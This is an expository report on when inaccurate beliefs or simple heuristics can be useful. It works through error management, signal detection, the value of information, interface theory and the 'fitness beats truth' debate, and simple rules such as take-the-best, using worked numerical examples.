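# Useful but inaccurate beliefs: heuristics, error costs and false-positive biases

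## Beliefs, heuristics and the two kinds of error

An inaccurate belief can be more useful to its holder than an accurate one. Researchers in psychology, biology, statistics and philosophy have given two main reasons for this. First, accuracy takes data, time and effort, so a rough belief may be the better choice. Second, some mistakes do far more harm than others, so it can be better to treat a danger as real even when it probably isn't there. Writers often conflate these two reasons, but one small case is enough to distinguish them.

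### A rustle in the grass

A walker on a path hears a low, dragging rustle in the grass. It is probably the wind, but it could be a snake. Suppose (these numbers are made up) that snakes make 20 of every 1,000 rustles along this path and the wind makes the other 980. Of these, 10 snake rustles and 90 wind rustles are low and dragging. Snakes therefore make 10 of every 100 low, dragging rustles, so the walker should put the chance of a snake at 10%.

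That 10% is a belief, which here means a degree of probability rather than the yes or no of everyday talk. Snakes cause 2% of all rustles. This is the base rate, meaning how often the thing in question is present before anyone looks at the evidence. Combining the base rate with the sound by the rules of probability gives the 10%, which is called the Bayesian benchmark. No single rustle can prove it right or wrong, but over many rustles like this one it is the most accurate belief that the walker's evidence allows, because a snake turns up about one time in ten.

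The walker still has to act, and can make two kinds of error. Stepping back from the wind is a false positive, or false alarm, which means treating something as present when it is absent. Walking on into a snake is a false negative, or miss, which means treating something as absent when it is present. Suppose a needless step back does one unit of harm, and walking into a snake does a hundred units more harm than stepping back would have. A miss is then a hundred times as harmful as a false alarm, which gives an error-cost ratio of 100. If ninety of a hundred low, dragging rustles are wind and ten are snakes, always stepping back leads to ninety errors and 90 units of harm, while never stepping back leads to only ten errors but 1,000 units of harm. *The Paranoid Optimist* (Haselton and Nettle, 2006) works through nearly the same case, with nine sticks for every snake and a miss up to fifty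 times as harmful as a false alarm.

How readily the walker steps back depends on a threshold, which is the strength of evidence, or the probability, at which the walker acts as if a snake were present. Lowering the threshold causes more false alarms and fewer misses, and raising it does the reverse. To reduce both kinds of error, the walker needs better discrimination, meaning evidence that separates snakes from wind more clearly, as keener hearing or shorter grass might provide.

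Hardly anyone does this arithmetic on a path. People follow something like "step back from any rustle near your feet", which ignores the pitch of the sound, the wind and the season. Such a rule is a heuristic, a simple rule for judging or choosing that ignores part of the available information. The definition leaves open how well the rule works. In *Heuristic decision making*, Gigerenzer and Gaissmaier (2011) describe the classical view that heuristics save effort and must therefore produce more errors. They instead treat the size of the errors as a question for testing.

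The walker who steps back can be rational in two senses. Epistemic rationality means believing what the evidence supports, which here is a 10% chance of a snake. Instrumental rationality means choosing what best serves one's goals, which here is stepping back. Someone who thinks "probably the wind" and steps back anyway is rational in both senses. A walker who becomes certain that there is a snake also steps back, perhaps a little faster, and stays just as safe, but holds a belief that the evidence does not support. Which action is useful, which belief is useful and which belief is rational are therefore three separate questions. People who argue about useful false beliefs often answer one of them and assume they have answered all three.

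### Two arguments

The economy argument starts from the time and effort that accuracy takes. To judge the size of a crack in a rock as a possible nest, an ant runs around inside on an irregular path for a fixed time, laying a scent trail, and leaves. Then it comes back, runs a different path, and estimates the size from how often it crosses the old trail. *Homo Heuristicus* (Gigerenzer and Brighton, 2009) reports that in nests half the size, ants crossed their old trails 1.96 times as often, where a perfect gauge would give 2, so a proper survey of the floor would gain the ant almost nothing.

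Gigerenzer and Brighton distinguish two cases that can justify using a simple rule. In an accuracy-effort trade-off, the simple rule is somewhat less accurate than a complex one, but it saves enough time and effort to make up for the loss. In what they call a less-is-more effect, the simple rule gives a cruder picture of the world but predicts it more accurately, and would do so even if gathering and processing information took no time or effort. This can happen because a rule with many adjustable parts tends to fit chance features of the sample it was learned from, which makes its predictions about new cases less accurate.

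Haselton and Buss (2000) set out the asymmetry argument, which does not depend on effort, in *Error Management Theory*. A decision-maker cannot minimise both kinds of error at once, and the two are rarely equally harmful. A rule that favours the less harmful error can therefore make more mistakes in total and still do less harm. The bias can go in either direction. Fire alarms go off too often because a missed fire is much worse than a false alarm. Scientists usually consider a false discovery worse than a missed one, so their statistical tests favour missed discoveries over false ones.

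So far, the asymmetry argument applies to behaviour and doesn't require beliefs. In *The Subtleties of Error Management*, McKay and Efferson (2010) give the example of a winnower, a machine that blows the chaff out of wheat. If lost wheat costs more than leftover chaff, the farmer turns the blower down and accepts some chaff in the sack. The machine then makes more errors of one kind than the other, as it should, but it has no beliefs. The argument therefore has a modest conclusion, that acting on something probably false can be beneficial, and an ambitious one, that believing it can be beneficial. The two are hard to tell apart partly because of how the word "belief" is used. Haselton and Nettle use "adopting a belief" to mean behaving or reasoning as if it were true, so by their standard anyone who steps back from the rustle believes there is a snake. As the term is used here, the walker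 believes there is a 10% chance of one.

Neither argument implies the other. Someone guessing which of two cities has more inhabitants usually loses the same amount by either mistake, yet the best rule may still be one that uses a single good clue and ignores the rest. A walker with unlimited time and perfect command of probability has no need to save effort, but would work out the 10% exactly and still step back, because one mistake is worse than the other. *Adaptive Rationality* (Haselton, Bryant and colleagues, 2009) accordingly puts heuristics and error management in separate categories when it sorts the evidence on human biases.

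A flawless reasoner gains no extra protection from believing in the snake, because a low threshold for acting already gives all the protection available. Anyone who defends the ambitious conclusion therefore has to explain why a real mind would distort its beliefs when it could simply lower its threshold. The usual explanation is that distortion saves effort. Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues (2013), in *The evolution of error*, suggest that brains often cannot keep track of all the relevant probabilities and costs, and that a standing bias might require less processing and allow faster action than a fresh calculation each time. This is plausible, but it is an extra premise that unequal costs do not establish.

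### Where the ideas came from

The oldest version of the asymmetry argument that Johnson and colleagues list is Blaise Pascal's, from the seventeenth century. In outline, Pascal argued that a person who wrongly believes in God loses little and a person who wrongly disbelieves loses everything, so the sensible course is to believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* (2008) puts the conclusion more carefully, as believing in God or at least taking steps to believe, and counts the passage as almost the first use of decision theory. The qualification about taking steps matters because most people can't believe a proposition at will, even though they can choose to bet on it.

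The economy argument took its modern form in the 1950s with Herbert Simon, who worked on both human decisions and computing. His view, known as bounded rationality, was that people mostly "satisfice" rather than look for the best option. A house-hunter who satisfices sets a standard and takes the first house that meets it. Limited brainpower was only part of the reason. In their account of Simon, Gigerenzer and Brighton point out that chess has a best line of play, but finding it takes too much calculation for any mind or computer.

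Meanwhile, researchers on perception were working out how people detect faint signals. Their signal detection theory splits a person's performance into discrimination and threshold. A radiologist who sends many healthy women for further tests may be bad at reading mammograms, or may read them very well and be unwilling to miss a cancer, and we can't tell which from a simple count of mistakes. Hahn and Harris (2014), in *What Does It Mean to be Biased*, date the formula for the best threshold to work by Peterson, Birdsall and Fox in 1954. Later writers cite David Green and John Swets's 1966 book for it.

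In the 1960s psychologists also tested how people change their minds, by drawing coloured chips from a bag and asking volunteers which of two mixtures it held. Hahn and Harris report that the main result was that people's beliefs moved in the right direction, but less far than the rules of probability required. The psychologists took this as a fairly favourable sign about human reasoning. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's work in the 1970s led to a harsher view. They explained a range of systematic errors in judgement by the heuristics that people use, and "heuristics and biases" became a single phrase. Gigerenzer and Brighton complain that these researchers designed virtually every experiment to show people breaking some rule of logic or probability. They are hardly neutral, since Gigerenzer's group has spent decades arguing for the other side, but they are right that the connotation of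 "heuristic" changed. For Simon's generation it had meant a method that makes computers smart.

Biologists had their own versions of this reasoning. In animal behaviour, the "life-dinner principle" holds that an animal does better to miss a meal than to lose its life. Randolph Nesse, an evolutionary medicine researcher, applied the same thinking to the body's defences, beginning with a 1994 book written with George Williams. Coughing, vomiting and panic do little harm compared with what they guard against, so a well-regulated body will trigger them far more often than necessary. In *The smoke detector principle*, Nesse (2018) gives the example of an animal that hears a noise that might be a lion. Running away uses 100 calories, while an attack would do harm equivalent to losing 10,000, so running is worthwhile if there is at least a 1% chance of a lion. When the chance is exactly 1%, an animal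 that responds optimally will run unnecessarily 99 times in 100.

Haselton and Buss brought the idea into the psychology of judgement in 2000. In their error management theory, they argued that natural selection shaped minds to favour whichever error did less harm to our ancestors' reproductive success. In courtship, they proposed that men overestimate women's sexual interest and that women underestimate men's willingness to commit.

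Johnson and colleagues list seventeen works that make the asymmetry argument, in fields from theology to international relations. Simon, Tversky and Kahneman are not included because the table covers only that argument. Johnson and colleagues note that few of the works cite each other, and they take the agreement as a sign that the phenomenon is robust. This seems a bit generous, because several of the works draw on signal detection theory. Haselton and Buss cite Green and Swets for the core of their reasoning, Haselton and Nettle refer readers to the same book for the derivation of their main equation, and Nesse also relies on signal detection. Where scholars did reach the argument independently, they agree mostly on arithmetic about costs, and it would be strange if they had disagreed. Their agreement is good evidence for the arithmetic, but much weaker evidence that human minds follow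 it, and weaker still that they follow it through false beliefs.

### Three meanings of "bias"

The word "bias" has caused much of the confusion. Hahn and Harris surveyed its uses in psychology and found almost opposite meanings, with some authors treating a bias as obviously irrational, others as rational, and others as neither. Three meanings matter for this subject, and this report gives each its own name.

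In research on judgement, a bias is usually a systematic departure from a standard of correct reasoning. A distorted belief is one that systematically departs from the Bayesian benchmark. For example, a walker who regularly puts the chance of a snake at 60% on hearing low, dragging rustles has a distorted belief.

In signal detection, bias refers to where the threshold is set. A pattern of action is biased if it produces more of one kind of error than the other, and this doesn't require a distorted belief. The walker who correctly believes there is a 10% chance of danger and always steps back commits ninety false alarms and no misses per hundred encounters.

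In statistics, by contrast, bias is the part of a prediction rule's error that stays the same whichever sample is drawn. Suppose the walker tries a new path, hears five rustles, and finds that none of them was a snake. The plain estimate of the snakes' share is 0 out of 5. It has no statistical bias, because over many samples of five such estimates average out at the true share. A more cautious rule adds one imaginary snake and one imaginary gust of wind, which makes 1 out of 7, or about 14%. This rule is biased because it pulls the estimate towards one half. Yet Hahn and Harris show that it comes closer to the truth on average across all possible true shares. For samples of five, the average squared error is about 0.024, against 0.033 for the plain estimate. The plain estimate is still more accurate when snakes cause very few or nearly all of the rustles, so even here the better rule depends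 on the path.

The word "unbiased" can also mislead. Haselton and Nettle call a decision unbiased when a person adopts a belief whenever the evidence is more likely if the belief is true than if it is false. They acknowledge that this maximises true beliefs only if both possibilities are equally common, and McKay and Efferson reply that they rarely are. In the rustle example, half of the snakes' rustles are low and dragging, compared with about 9% of the wind's, so a snake's rustle is more than five times as likely as the wind's to sound that way. Under the "unbiased" rule, a walker who hears this sound should conclude that there is a snake, but would be wrong nine times in ten because the wind causes far more rustles than snakes do.

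## Why successful action does not always require accurate belief

According to the philosopher Patricia Churchland, a brain's main job is to get the body where it needs to be to survive. Many people assume instead that evolution must have given us mostly accurate beliefs, since an animal that misjudges its surroundings tends to die young. The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that nothing in biology even suggests that cognition has any proper function except to arrive at true beliefs. *Fusions of Consciousness*, by the psychologist Donald Hoffman's research group, quotes Fodor to disagree with him and sides with Churchland.

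The argument for Churchland's side begins with natural selection, which acts on what organisms do and what then happens to them. Learning from reward and punishment works in much the same way, because an animal repeats whatever turned out well. A belief can influence either process only through the behaviour it produces, so if an accurate belief and an inaccurate one lead to the same action, neither process favours one over the other. Selection therefore favours accuracy only where it leads to better action.

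Sommer, Musolino and Hemmer argue in *Toward A Cognitive Science Of Beliefs* that an irrational belief can spread if it reliably produces useful behaviour, as unjustified self-confidence might if it wins someone more mates. Ryan McKay and Daniel Dennett looked at how often this really happens in 2009. Sommer and colleagues also report Fodor's distinction between single beliefs and the general processes that produce them, which limits the argument. The belief that you haven't painted a picture lately probably does nothing for you, but it comes from memory and inference, which are very useful, and selection shapes those processes far more than it shapes single beliefs. So having many useless true beliefs is no evidence that the mind seeks something other than truth, and having one useful false belief is only weak evidence of it.

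### What a piece of information is worth

Decision theory makes the argument exact by defining the value of a piece of information as how much better a decision-maker can expect to do with it than without it.

Suppose an animal at a waterhole hears a noise, and the chance of a threat is 30%. Fleeing needlessly loses the animal 1 unit, and staying when the threat is real loses it 20 units more than fleeing would (these numbers are invented too). The expected loss is 0.7 units from fleeing (0.7 × 1) and 6 from staying (0.3 × 20), so the animal should flee. The same is true whenever the chance of a threat is above 1 in 21, or about 4.8%. Animals that put the chance at 5%, 30% and 95% would therefore all flee and fare equally well.

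Suppose the animal can sniff the air before it decides, and the smell will move its belief to either 20% or 40%, with equal chances. Its belief will become more accurate, but it will flee in both cases, so sniffing does not improve its decision.

A better nose might move the animal's belief to either 1% or 50%. Weighted by their probabilities, the new beliefs must average to the old one, so the belief falls to 1% about 41% of the time. At 50% the animal still flees. At 1% it stays, which reduces its expected loss from 0.99 to 0.20. That saves 0.79 units about 41% of the time, so the sniff is worth about 0.32 units on average.

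| What the animal learns | What it does | Expected cost | Value of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Flees | 0.70 | – |
| The chance is 20% or 40% | Flees either way | 0.70 | 0 |
| The chance is 1% or 50% | Stays at 1%, flees at 50% | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| Whether the threat is real | Flees only from real threats | 0 | 0.70 |

If the animal loses 0.4 units by taking time to sniff, it should run without sniffing, even though it will know less than it could have. Even certainty would be worth only 0.7 units, the amount the animal expects to lose by fleeing every time.

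Higher stakes don't always make information more valuable. If a miss caused a loss of 100 units, then at a 1% chance of danger the expected loss would be 1.00 from staying and 0.99 from fleeing. The animal would flee whatever it smelled, so the better nose would have no value.

### Free information and the ideal agent

None of the values in the table is negative, and the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that for an ideal agent none could be. The proof compares two ways of choosing. An agent can pick one act now, or it can wait for the result of an observation and then pick whichever act looks best. In symbols, let P(e) be the probability of each possible result e, and U(a, e) the expected utility of act a given that result. Then:

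max over a of [ Σ P(e) × U(a, e) ] ≤ Σ P(e) × [ max over a of U(a, e) ]

The left side is the best the agent can do by choosing now, and the right side is what it can expect by waiting. The right side can't be smaller, because an agent that waits can still do what it would have done without the result. The two sides are equal when the same act is best whatever the result, as with the sniff that leads to 20% or 40%.

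The theorem assumes that getting the information takes no time or money. It also assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and knows that it will revise its beliefs by the rules of probability. Finally, it assumes that getting the information does not change the options, the facts or what the agent values, so a reader who spoils a detective novel by turning to the last page is not a counterexample.

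Good's result also holds only in expectation, and that expectation is calculated from the agent's own probabilities. An animal that sniffs and then stays because its estimate of the threat fell to 1% will still meet a real threat once in a hundred such cases, and it would then have done better not to sniff. The result guarantees nothing for an animal that misreads smells. If it mistakes a 10% chance of a threat for a 1% chance, it will stay, with an expected loss of 2, when fleeing would have meant a loss of 0.9.

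A related theorem, which goes back to the statistician David Blackwell in the 1950s, compares coarser and finer ways of dividing up the world. In *When Does Less Information Pay?*, Shtraukh-Adamsky, Adamsky and colleagues (2026) checked it exhaustively in a world with four equally likely states (00, 01, 10 and 11). An agent has to name the first digit, name the second, or judge whether the two differ. They listed every way of grouping the states, then split the groups more finely wherever possible. In 135 comparisons, the agent's best possible accuracy rose 90 times, stayed the same 45 times and never fell.

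An agent with less information about the world can act more successfully than one with more, if its information is more relevant to the task. Consider a world with four equally likely states, 00, 01, 10 and 11, where the task is to name the first digit. An agent that distinguishes only states beginning with 0 from states beginning with 1 has one bit of information and is always right. Another agent recognises 01 and 11 individually but can't tell 00 from 10. It has 1.5 bits on average, yet it is right only three times in four. This advantage appears only when comparing different agents, since taking distinctions away from a given agent never helps it.

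More accurate information does not harm an ideal agent that gets it without effort. Anyone who argues that inaccuracy is useful therefore has to identify a burden that accuracy imposes or a limit on the agent. The obvious burden is processing, which *The evolution of lossy compression* (2015) counts as part of an organism's fitness alongside its error rate. The limit might be that the agent can distinguish only a few sensations, or that its brain can't keep what it believes separate from what it does.

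Trade-offs and constraints can also explain false beliefs, so a false belief doesn't show that selection favoured the falsehood. Sommer and colleagues argue that even a mind built purely for truth would hold many false beliefs. It would have to give up some reliability to form beliefs quickly, and some more to form enough of them, since a mind that accepted only what was certain would know almost nothing. It would also reach false conclusions by reasoning correctly from false premises.

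### Better safe than sorry

Stephen Stich's 1990 book *The Fragmentation of Reason* contains the best-known philosophical attack on the idea that evolution guarantees accurate minds. Stich argued that selection need not produce the best possible design and is not the only force in evolution. He also used the asymmetry argument to claim that even a very well-designed mind might be inaccurate. For example, an omnivore with plenty to eat may leave more descendants if it judges food poisonous on slight evidence, even though it will hold more false beliefs than one that waits for stronger evidence.

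Philosophers have given examples of inaccurate perceptions that are useful. A contributor to the blog Leiter Reports (2019) recalls Christopher Peacocke's example of a prey animal that survives more often because it sees a predator 30 feet away as only 20 feet away. The contributor also points to Adrienne Prettyman's work on real cases in which systematic inaccuracies in human spatial vision help people tell things apart.

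Stich treats concluding that a food is poisonous and refusing to eat it as one step. In 2001, Christopher Stephens replied with a model that includes desires as well as beliefs, and concluded that selection favours reliable ways of forming beliefs in a broad range of circumstances, but not all. Desires matter because the same belief then has to guide action under different needs.

An exaggerated belief that is harmless in one set of circumstances can become harmful when they change. On an ordinary day at the waterhole, an animal that believes the chance of a threat is 90%, when it is really 30%, loses nothing, because both beliefs lead it to flee. Now suppose a drought raises the loss from fleeing needlessly from 1 unit to 30. At the true chance of 30%, fleeing has an expected loss of 21 units and staying has an expected loss of 6, so an animal with the accurate belief stays and drinks. The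 animal that believes 90% expects to lose 18 units by staying and only 3 by fleeing, so it flees, and on average loses 15 units more than it would have by staying.

Peacocke's prey has the same problem if it also sees a stream it has to jump as narrower than it is. Stich's case is therefore strongest for a belief that informs one decision with fairly constant stakes, and it weakens as the belief is used for more purposes.

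### The "fitness beats truth" theorem

Hoffman's group go much further than Stich. Their "interface theory" compares perception to a computer desktop, whose icons help people use the machine by hiding what goes on inside it. They argue that evolution drives accurate perception to extinction. Their evidence includes computer simulations and a theorem, which many summaries conflate although they concern different things.

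The simulations model how an organism's senses divide up the world. Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, illustrate them with a frog whose eggs survive only in moderately salty water. Suppose the frog sees saltiness in four colours. A "veridical" frog, whose perception matches the world, sees a different colour for each quarter of the range from fresh to very salty. An "interface" frog sees one colour for the best pools, another for the next best and so on, so water slightly too fresh looks the same as water slightly too salty. The interface frog picks better pools, and its descendants come to dominate the population.

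The inaccurate perception wins because four colours are too few to show every level of saltiness. Blackwell's result implies that a frog that could see every level would choose at least as well. Hoffman's own summary in *The Interface Theory of Perception* includes this constraint by comparing perceptions "of equal complexity".

The theorem in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, by Prakash, Kyle Stephens and colleagues, compares two strategies for using the sensations an organism already has. In the model, organisms compete for territories or foods that they know only through their senses. An organism following the "Truth" strategy works out the most probable state of the world behind each sensation, then picks the sensation whose most probable state would bring the most fitness. An organism following the "Fitness-only" strategy averages the fitness of all the states that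 could lie behind each sensation, weighted by their probability, and picks the sensation with the highest average.

Their example has three foods and two sensations, here called A and B:

| Food | Fitness from eating it | Chance after sensation A | Chance after sensation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 20 | 8% | 20% |
| Middling | 4 | 69% | 20% |
| Worst | 3 | 23% | 60% |
| Average fitness | | 5.0 | 6.6 |

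The Truth organism takes A to be the middling food and B the worst, so it eats A and gets 5.0 on average. The Fitness-only organism notices that B is more likely to be the best food, so it eats B and gets 6.6.

Prakash and colleagues then prove that Fitness-only never gets a lower expected payoff from its first choice than Truth does. If the organism has n possible sensations, they estimate that Fitness-only strictly dominates Truth with a probability of at least (n − 3)/(n − 1). This minimum is 50% for five sensations and 98% for 101.

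The arithmetic in the example is right, but the labels are misleading. The Fitness-only organism acts on the full set of Bayesian probabilities. The Truth organism computes the same probabilities but discards all but the largest, like a walker who decides that a rustle is probably the wind and keeps walking. The theorem shows that acting on a best guess does worse than acting on accurate probabilities, which is useful to know but hardly shows that fitness beats truth.

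Prakash and colleagues defend their Truth strategy, which picks the most probable scene, as a standard way to model vision. They reject the view that perception is inference about the real world. According to the abstract of the published *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, the theorem starts from that view and shows where it leads. Yet they acknowledge that the standard view also allows other ways of getting from probabilities to an estimate, and a defender of accurate perception can keep all the probabilities.

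The 98% figure is also less impressive than it looks. It is a proportion of all possible fitness functions and prior probabilities, with no assumed connection between the two, and real environments are nothing like a random draw from that collection. Slightly saltier water, for example, usually has slightly different effects. Berke and colleagues point out that if similar things didn't have similar payoffs, perceiving them would be of little use.

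*On the Evolution of Subjective Experience* (2020) calls the theorem circular, since evolution by definition favours whatever improves fitness. It also objects that the theorem doesn't explain how an organism finds out which features matter for fitness. The second objection seems right, because Prakash and colleagues assume that the organism already knows the fitness function, the prior probabilities and how the world produces its sensations. They therefore credit it with a lot of accurate knowledge while arguing that it has no use for truth.

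The Psychonomic Society's *Is Interface Theory a Special Case of Q-morphs or Full-blown Solipsism?* separately objects that the simulations confuse perception with behaviour, because what a simulated organism sees amounts to what it does. The Psychonomic Society's *Exploring the interface theory of perception* responds to the charge that the interface theorists' veridical rivals are straw men. It says the theorists tested every possible definition of veridical perception and none could compete. That may answer the charge against the simulations, but it doesn't rescue the theorem, where the losing organism misuses its probabilities.

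### One perception, many goals

In the reply that has done most to change the debate, Berke and colleagues argued that a single way of seeing will end up roughly accurate if it has to serve many unrelated goals. If the frog also ate fly larvae, which are most nutritious in fresh water, it couldn't use its egg-laying colours to find the best ones, because slightly fresh and slightly salty pools look identical to it. It could get by if its colours changed whenever it became hungry, but human perception, at least, doesn't seem to work like that. A stick looks much the same whether you want to burn it or fight with it.

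They tested this by modifying the interface theorists' simulations. Each simulated agent saw eleven quantities of a resource as either red or green, according to a fixed rule it inherited. In each of 100 rounds, it was offered between two and eleven of these quantities. It knew each quantity's payoff for the current task, worked out which colour had the higher average payoff, and chose a quantity of that colour. Agents with higher total payoffs had more offspring, with occasional mutations, over 1,500 generations.

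Berke and colleagues counted a rule as veridical if it kept the quantities in order, such as by showing one to five as green and six to eleven as red. About 99% of the rules in the starting population failed this test. They also excluded tasks in which more was always better or always worse, because an interface rule for those tasks is automatically veridical. With one task, veridical rules came to dominate in only 8% of the simulations, much as Hoffman's group had found. The figure was 12% with five tasks, more than half with 200, and 97% with 2,000.

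When the tasks were different enough, veridical rules could win with just two of them rather than thousands. They won every time when the two tasks' payoffs barely overlapped, and 91% of the time when the payoffs overlapped by about half.

The simulations show that perception comes to respect the order of things in the world, but not that it becomes precise. Calling an agent "veridical" when it sees eleven quantities in only two colours overstates its accuracy. The results also depend on perception staying the same when goals change. Many psychologists believe that it does, but Berke and colleagues concede that the matter is deeply controversial and present their argument as conditional on that assumption. They allow that interface theory may describe a dung beetle's perception, since the beetle perhaps has only one goal for its ball of dung.

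In 2012, Hoffman and a colleague doubted that extra goals would make perception more accurate, but left the question open until somebody worked out the mathematics. Dalla Riva did so in *Between Interface and Truth* (2026) for organisms with one fixed way of perceiving. The central quantity is the distance between two states of the world, defined as the squared difference in their value for a task, averaged over all the tasks the organism faces. The organism can see two states as identical without loss if the distance between them is zero, but confusing them harms its performance if the distance is greater.

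Suppose, using invented numbers, that a slightly fresh pool and a slightly salty one are equally common. Both are worth 5 to the frog for laying eggs, but for finding larvae the fresh pool is worth 8 and the salty one 2. If the frog faces each task half the time, the distance between the pools is (0 + 36)/2 = 18. A frog that can't tell them apart will estimate both at 5 for larvae and be wrong by 3 each time. Its squared error will average (0 + 9)/2 = 4.5 over the two tasks, compared with zero for a frog that only lays eggs.

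Selection in this model therefore preserves the distinctions that an organism's tasks require, as far as the number of available sensations permits, and does nothing to preserve the rest. Dalla Riva recovers both sides' results as special cases. With one task and enough sensations, neither the interface organism nor the veridical one makes errors, so perceiving fitness has no advantage over perceiving truth. With many tasks, the organism has to register most of the world's differences. Dalla Riva also quotes an earlier critic, who argues that even simple animals need to perceive more than how good or bad their salt level is. From that alone, they can tell that something is wrong, but not whether to seek salt or avoid it.

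The dispute isn't over. *Three Dimensional Spatial Cognition* (2024), which deals with bees and bats, holds that short cuts are enough for some tasks but that vision needs a faithful model of the surroundings, so in vision "fitness needs truth". But *Interfacing consciousness* still holds that when you see an apple, the probability that one is really there is almost certainly zero. Dalla Riva's proof can't settle that kind of question because it assumes a world with definite states, though it does undercut the claim that selection generally works against perceiving differences between those states.

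These models are about perception. Extending them to beliefs is a further step, but a plausible one, because people use the same belief for even more purposes than the same sensation. Someone who knows how deep a river is can use that to decide whether to wade, fish, build a bridge or let a child swim. But a belief about the correct interpretation of quantum mechanics guides hardly any action for most people, so selection has little direct effect on whether they get it right.

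Accuracy can also fail to evolve where it would help only slightly. Dalla Riva ran simulations with eleven states and eleven sensations, enough for perfect perception. When the tasks clearly separated every state, about 65% of the population ended up perceiving all eleven correctly. When some states differed only slightly in their consequences, that share fell, in most cases to almost nothing, because mutations disrupted the fine distinctions faster than selection could restore them. Yet the least accurate populations had the smallest average losses, since the states they confused were nearly interchangeable for their tasks.

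## How a simple rule can predict better than a complex one

Most learners, whether people or statistical programs, have to estimate how the world works from a limited number of cases, and every extra estimate is another chance for error. Good's theorem that free information never harms an ideal agent doesn't rule out a less-is-more effect for these learners, because the ideal agent starts with a complete set of probabilities and revises them flawlessly.

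### Bias, variance and noise

Statisticians divide the expected squared error of a prediction into three parts:

expected squared error = (statistical bias)² + variance + irreducible noise

If we drew many samples of the same size and made a prediction from each, the statistical bias would be the gap between the average prediction and the truth. The variance would be how much the predictions differ from sample to sample, measured as their average squared distance from the average prediction. The noise is the unpredictable variation in the case being predicted, which no rule can reduce.

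Suppose a bus is 10 minutes late on average, and its daily delay has a standard deviation of 6 minutes. One passenger always guesses that the average is 8. The guess is 2 minutes too low, so its squared bias is 4, and it has no variance because it doesn't depend on any sample. Another passenger averages the delays observed so far. This estimate has no statistical bias, but its variance is 36 divided by the number of days, so its expected squared error is 9 after four days and 2.25 after sixteen. The fixed guess has the lower expected error until there are nine days of data, when the two are equal. Predicting tomorrow's delay instead of the average would add the daily variance of 36 to both errors, so the ranking would not change.

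More thinking time would not help the second passenger, because four days of buses provide limited information. But the first passenger needed some basis for guessing 8. A fixed guess of 2 would have a squared error of 64, and averaging would beat it from the first day. A simple rule avoids variance by assuming something about the world, so its accuracy depends on how close that assumption is to the truth.

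### Overfitting

Gigerenzer and Brighton illustrate the trade-off with London's daily temperatures in 2000. They drew random samples of 30 observations and fitted polynomials of different degrees to them. A polynomial of higher degree can turn more often, up to eleven times for degree 12. The higher the degree, the more closely the curve fitted the sample. But the error on new observations fell only up to degree 4 and then rose. The more flexible curves had overfitted, meaning that they followed chance ups and downs in the sample as well as the seasons.

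Nobody knows the true curve behind London's weather, so they repeated the exercise for an imaginary place whose temperatures followed a curve of degree 3, plus noise. Curves of degree 1 and 2 can't take that shape and are therefore biased, while those of degree 3 and above can match it exactly and have no bias. Degree 3 predicted best, but degree 2 predicted better than degree 10 despite its bias.

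### Take-the-best and tallying

Most research on simple rules uses paired comparisons, such as judging which of two cities has more inhabitants. The clues used to decide are called cues, and a cue's validity is how often it points to the right answer when the two options differ on it. For example, if someone has seen 20 pairs of cities in which only one had a top football team, and the city with the team was larger in 19 of them, the validity of that cue is 95%.

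Here are three invented cities of unknown size:

| Cue | Validity | City A | City B | City C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top football team | 95% | Yes | Yes | No |
| University | 80% | Yes | No | No |
| Airport | 70% | No | Yes | Yes |
| Main railway line | 60% | No | Yes | Yes |

Someone using take-the-best goes through the cues from most to least valid, stops at the first one on which the cities differ, and chooses the city it favours. A and B both have football teams, but only A has a university, so they choose A without considering the airport or railway. Someone using tallying counts the cues in favour of each city, giving them equal weight, and chooses B by three to two. Between A and C, take-the-best picks A because only A has a football team, while tallying produces a tie that is settled by a coin toss.

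The two rules need little from the data. Tallying needs only the direction of each cue, such as whether having a university suggests a larger or smaller city. Take-the-best also needs a ranking of the cues. Multiple linear regression, a standard statistical method for such problems, needs a numerical weight for every cue, adjusted for its overlap with the others.

In *Learning From Small Samples* (2015), Şimşek and Buckmann use simple algebra to show that a cue's direction can be learned quickly. If a cue is right 80% of the time, a learner who has seen one example has an 80% chance of having the direction right, and so will answer new questions correctly 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). After three examples, accuracy rises to 74%, and its maximum is 80%. For cues of any validity, one example is enough to reach at least 83% of the best possible accuracy.

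### The contests

In the 1970s, the psychologist Robyn Dawes and others found that equal weights predicted almost as well as regression, and sometimes better. Gigerenzer and Brighton recall that distinguished members of his audiences called the results impossible. The early tests favoured equal weights slightly, because the researchers tested only regression on new cases. Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein corrected this in 1999 with 20 data sets from fields such as biology, economics and sociology. They fitted every method to half of the objects in each data set, tested it on the other half, and repeated this 1,000 times.

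*The Robust Beauty of Ordinary Information* (Katsikopoulos, Schooler and Hertwig, 2010) gives the average scores on the new cases for two versions of the contest. One version converted numerical cues to yes-or-no cues, so a city's temperature, for instance, counted only as above or below the median. The other used the original numbers.

| Method | Yes-or-no cues | Original numbers |
|---|---|---|
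| Naive Bayes (all cues, treated as independent) | 73% | – |
| Take-the-best | 71% | 76% |
| Tallying | 69% | – |
| Regression | 68% | 76% |
| Minimalist (like take-the-best, with cues in random order) | 65% | – |

The well-known result that take-the-best and tallying both beat regression comes from the yes-or-no version of the data. With the original numbers, take-the-best and regression tied. Because take-the-best stops at the first useful cue, it looked up an average of only 2.4 cues per question in the yes-or-no version, while the methods that used every cue looked up 7.7. Experienced decision theorists had expected take-the-best to do 5 to 10 percentage points worse than regression.

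Naive Bayes, which uses every cue but ignores the overlap between them, had the best score in the yes-or-no version. This suggests that take-the-best did well because it also ignored the overlap, not because it ignored most of the cues. Gigerenzer and Brighton found further evidence when they altered take-the-best to rank each cue by how well it worked on the cases that earlier cues had left undecided. The altered rule fits known cases better, but in comparing city populations, its accuracy on new cases dropped to about that of more complex methods.

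In 2003, Chater and colleagues compared take-the-best on the city problem with four methods that can capture far more complicated patterns than regression: a neural network, two methods based on remembered examples, and a program that builds decision trees. Take-the-best did at least as well as all of them when trained on up to 40% of the cities, but worse when trained on more. Brighton later pointed out that the test cases had included the training cases, which favors methods that overfit. With separate test cases, take-the-best did better than the others at every sample size.

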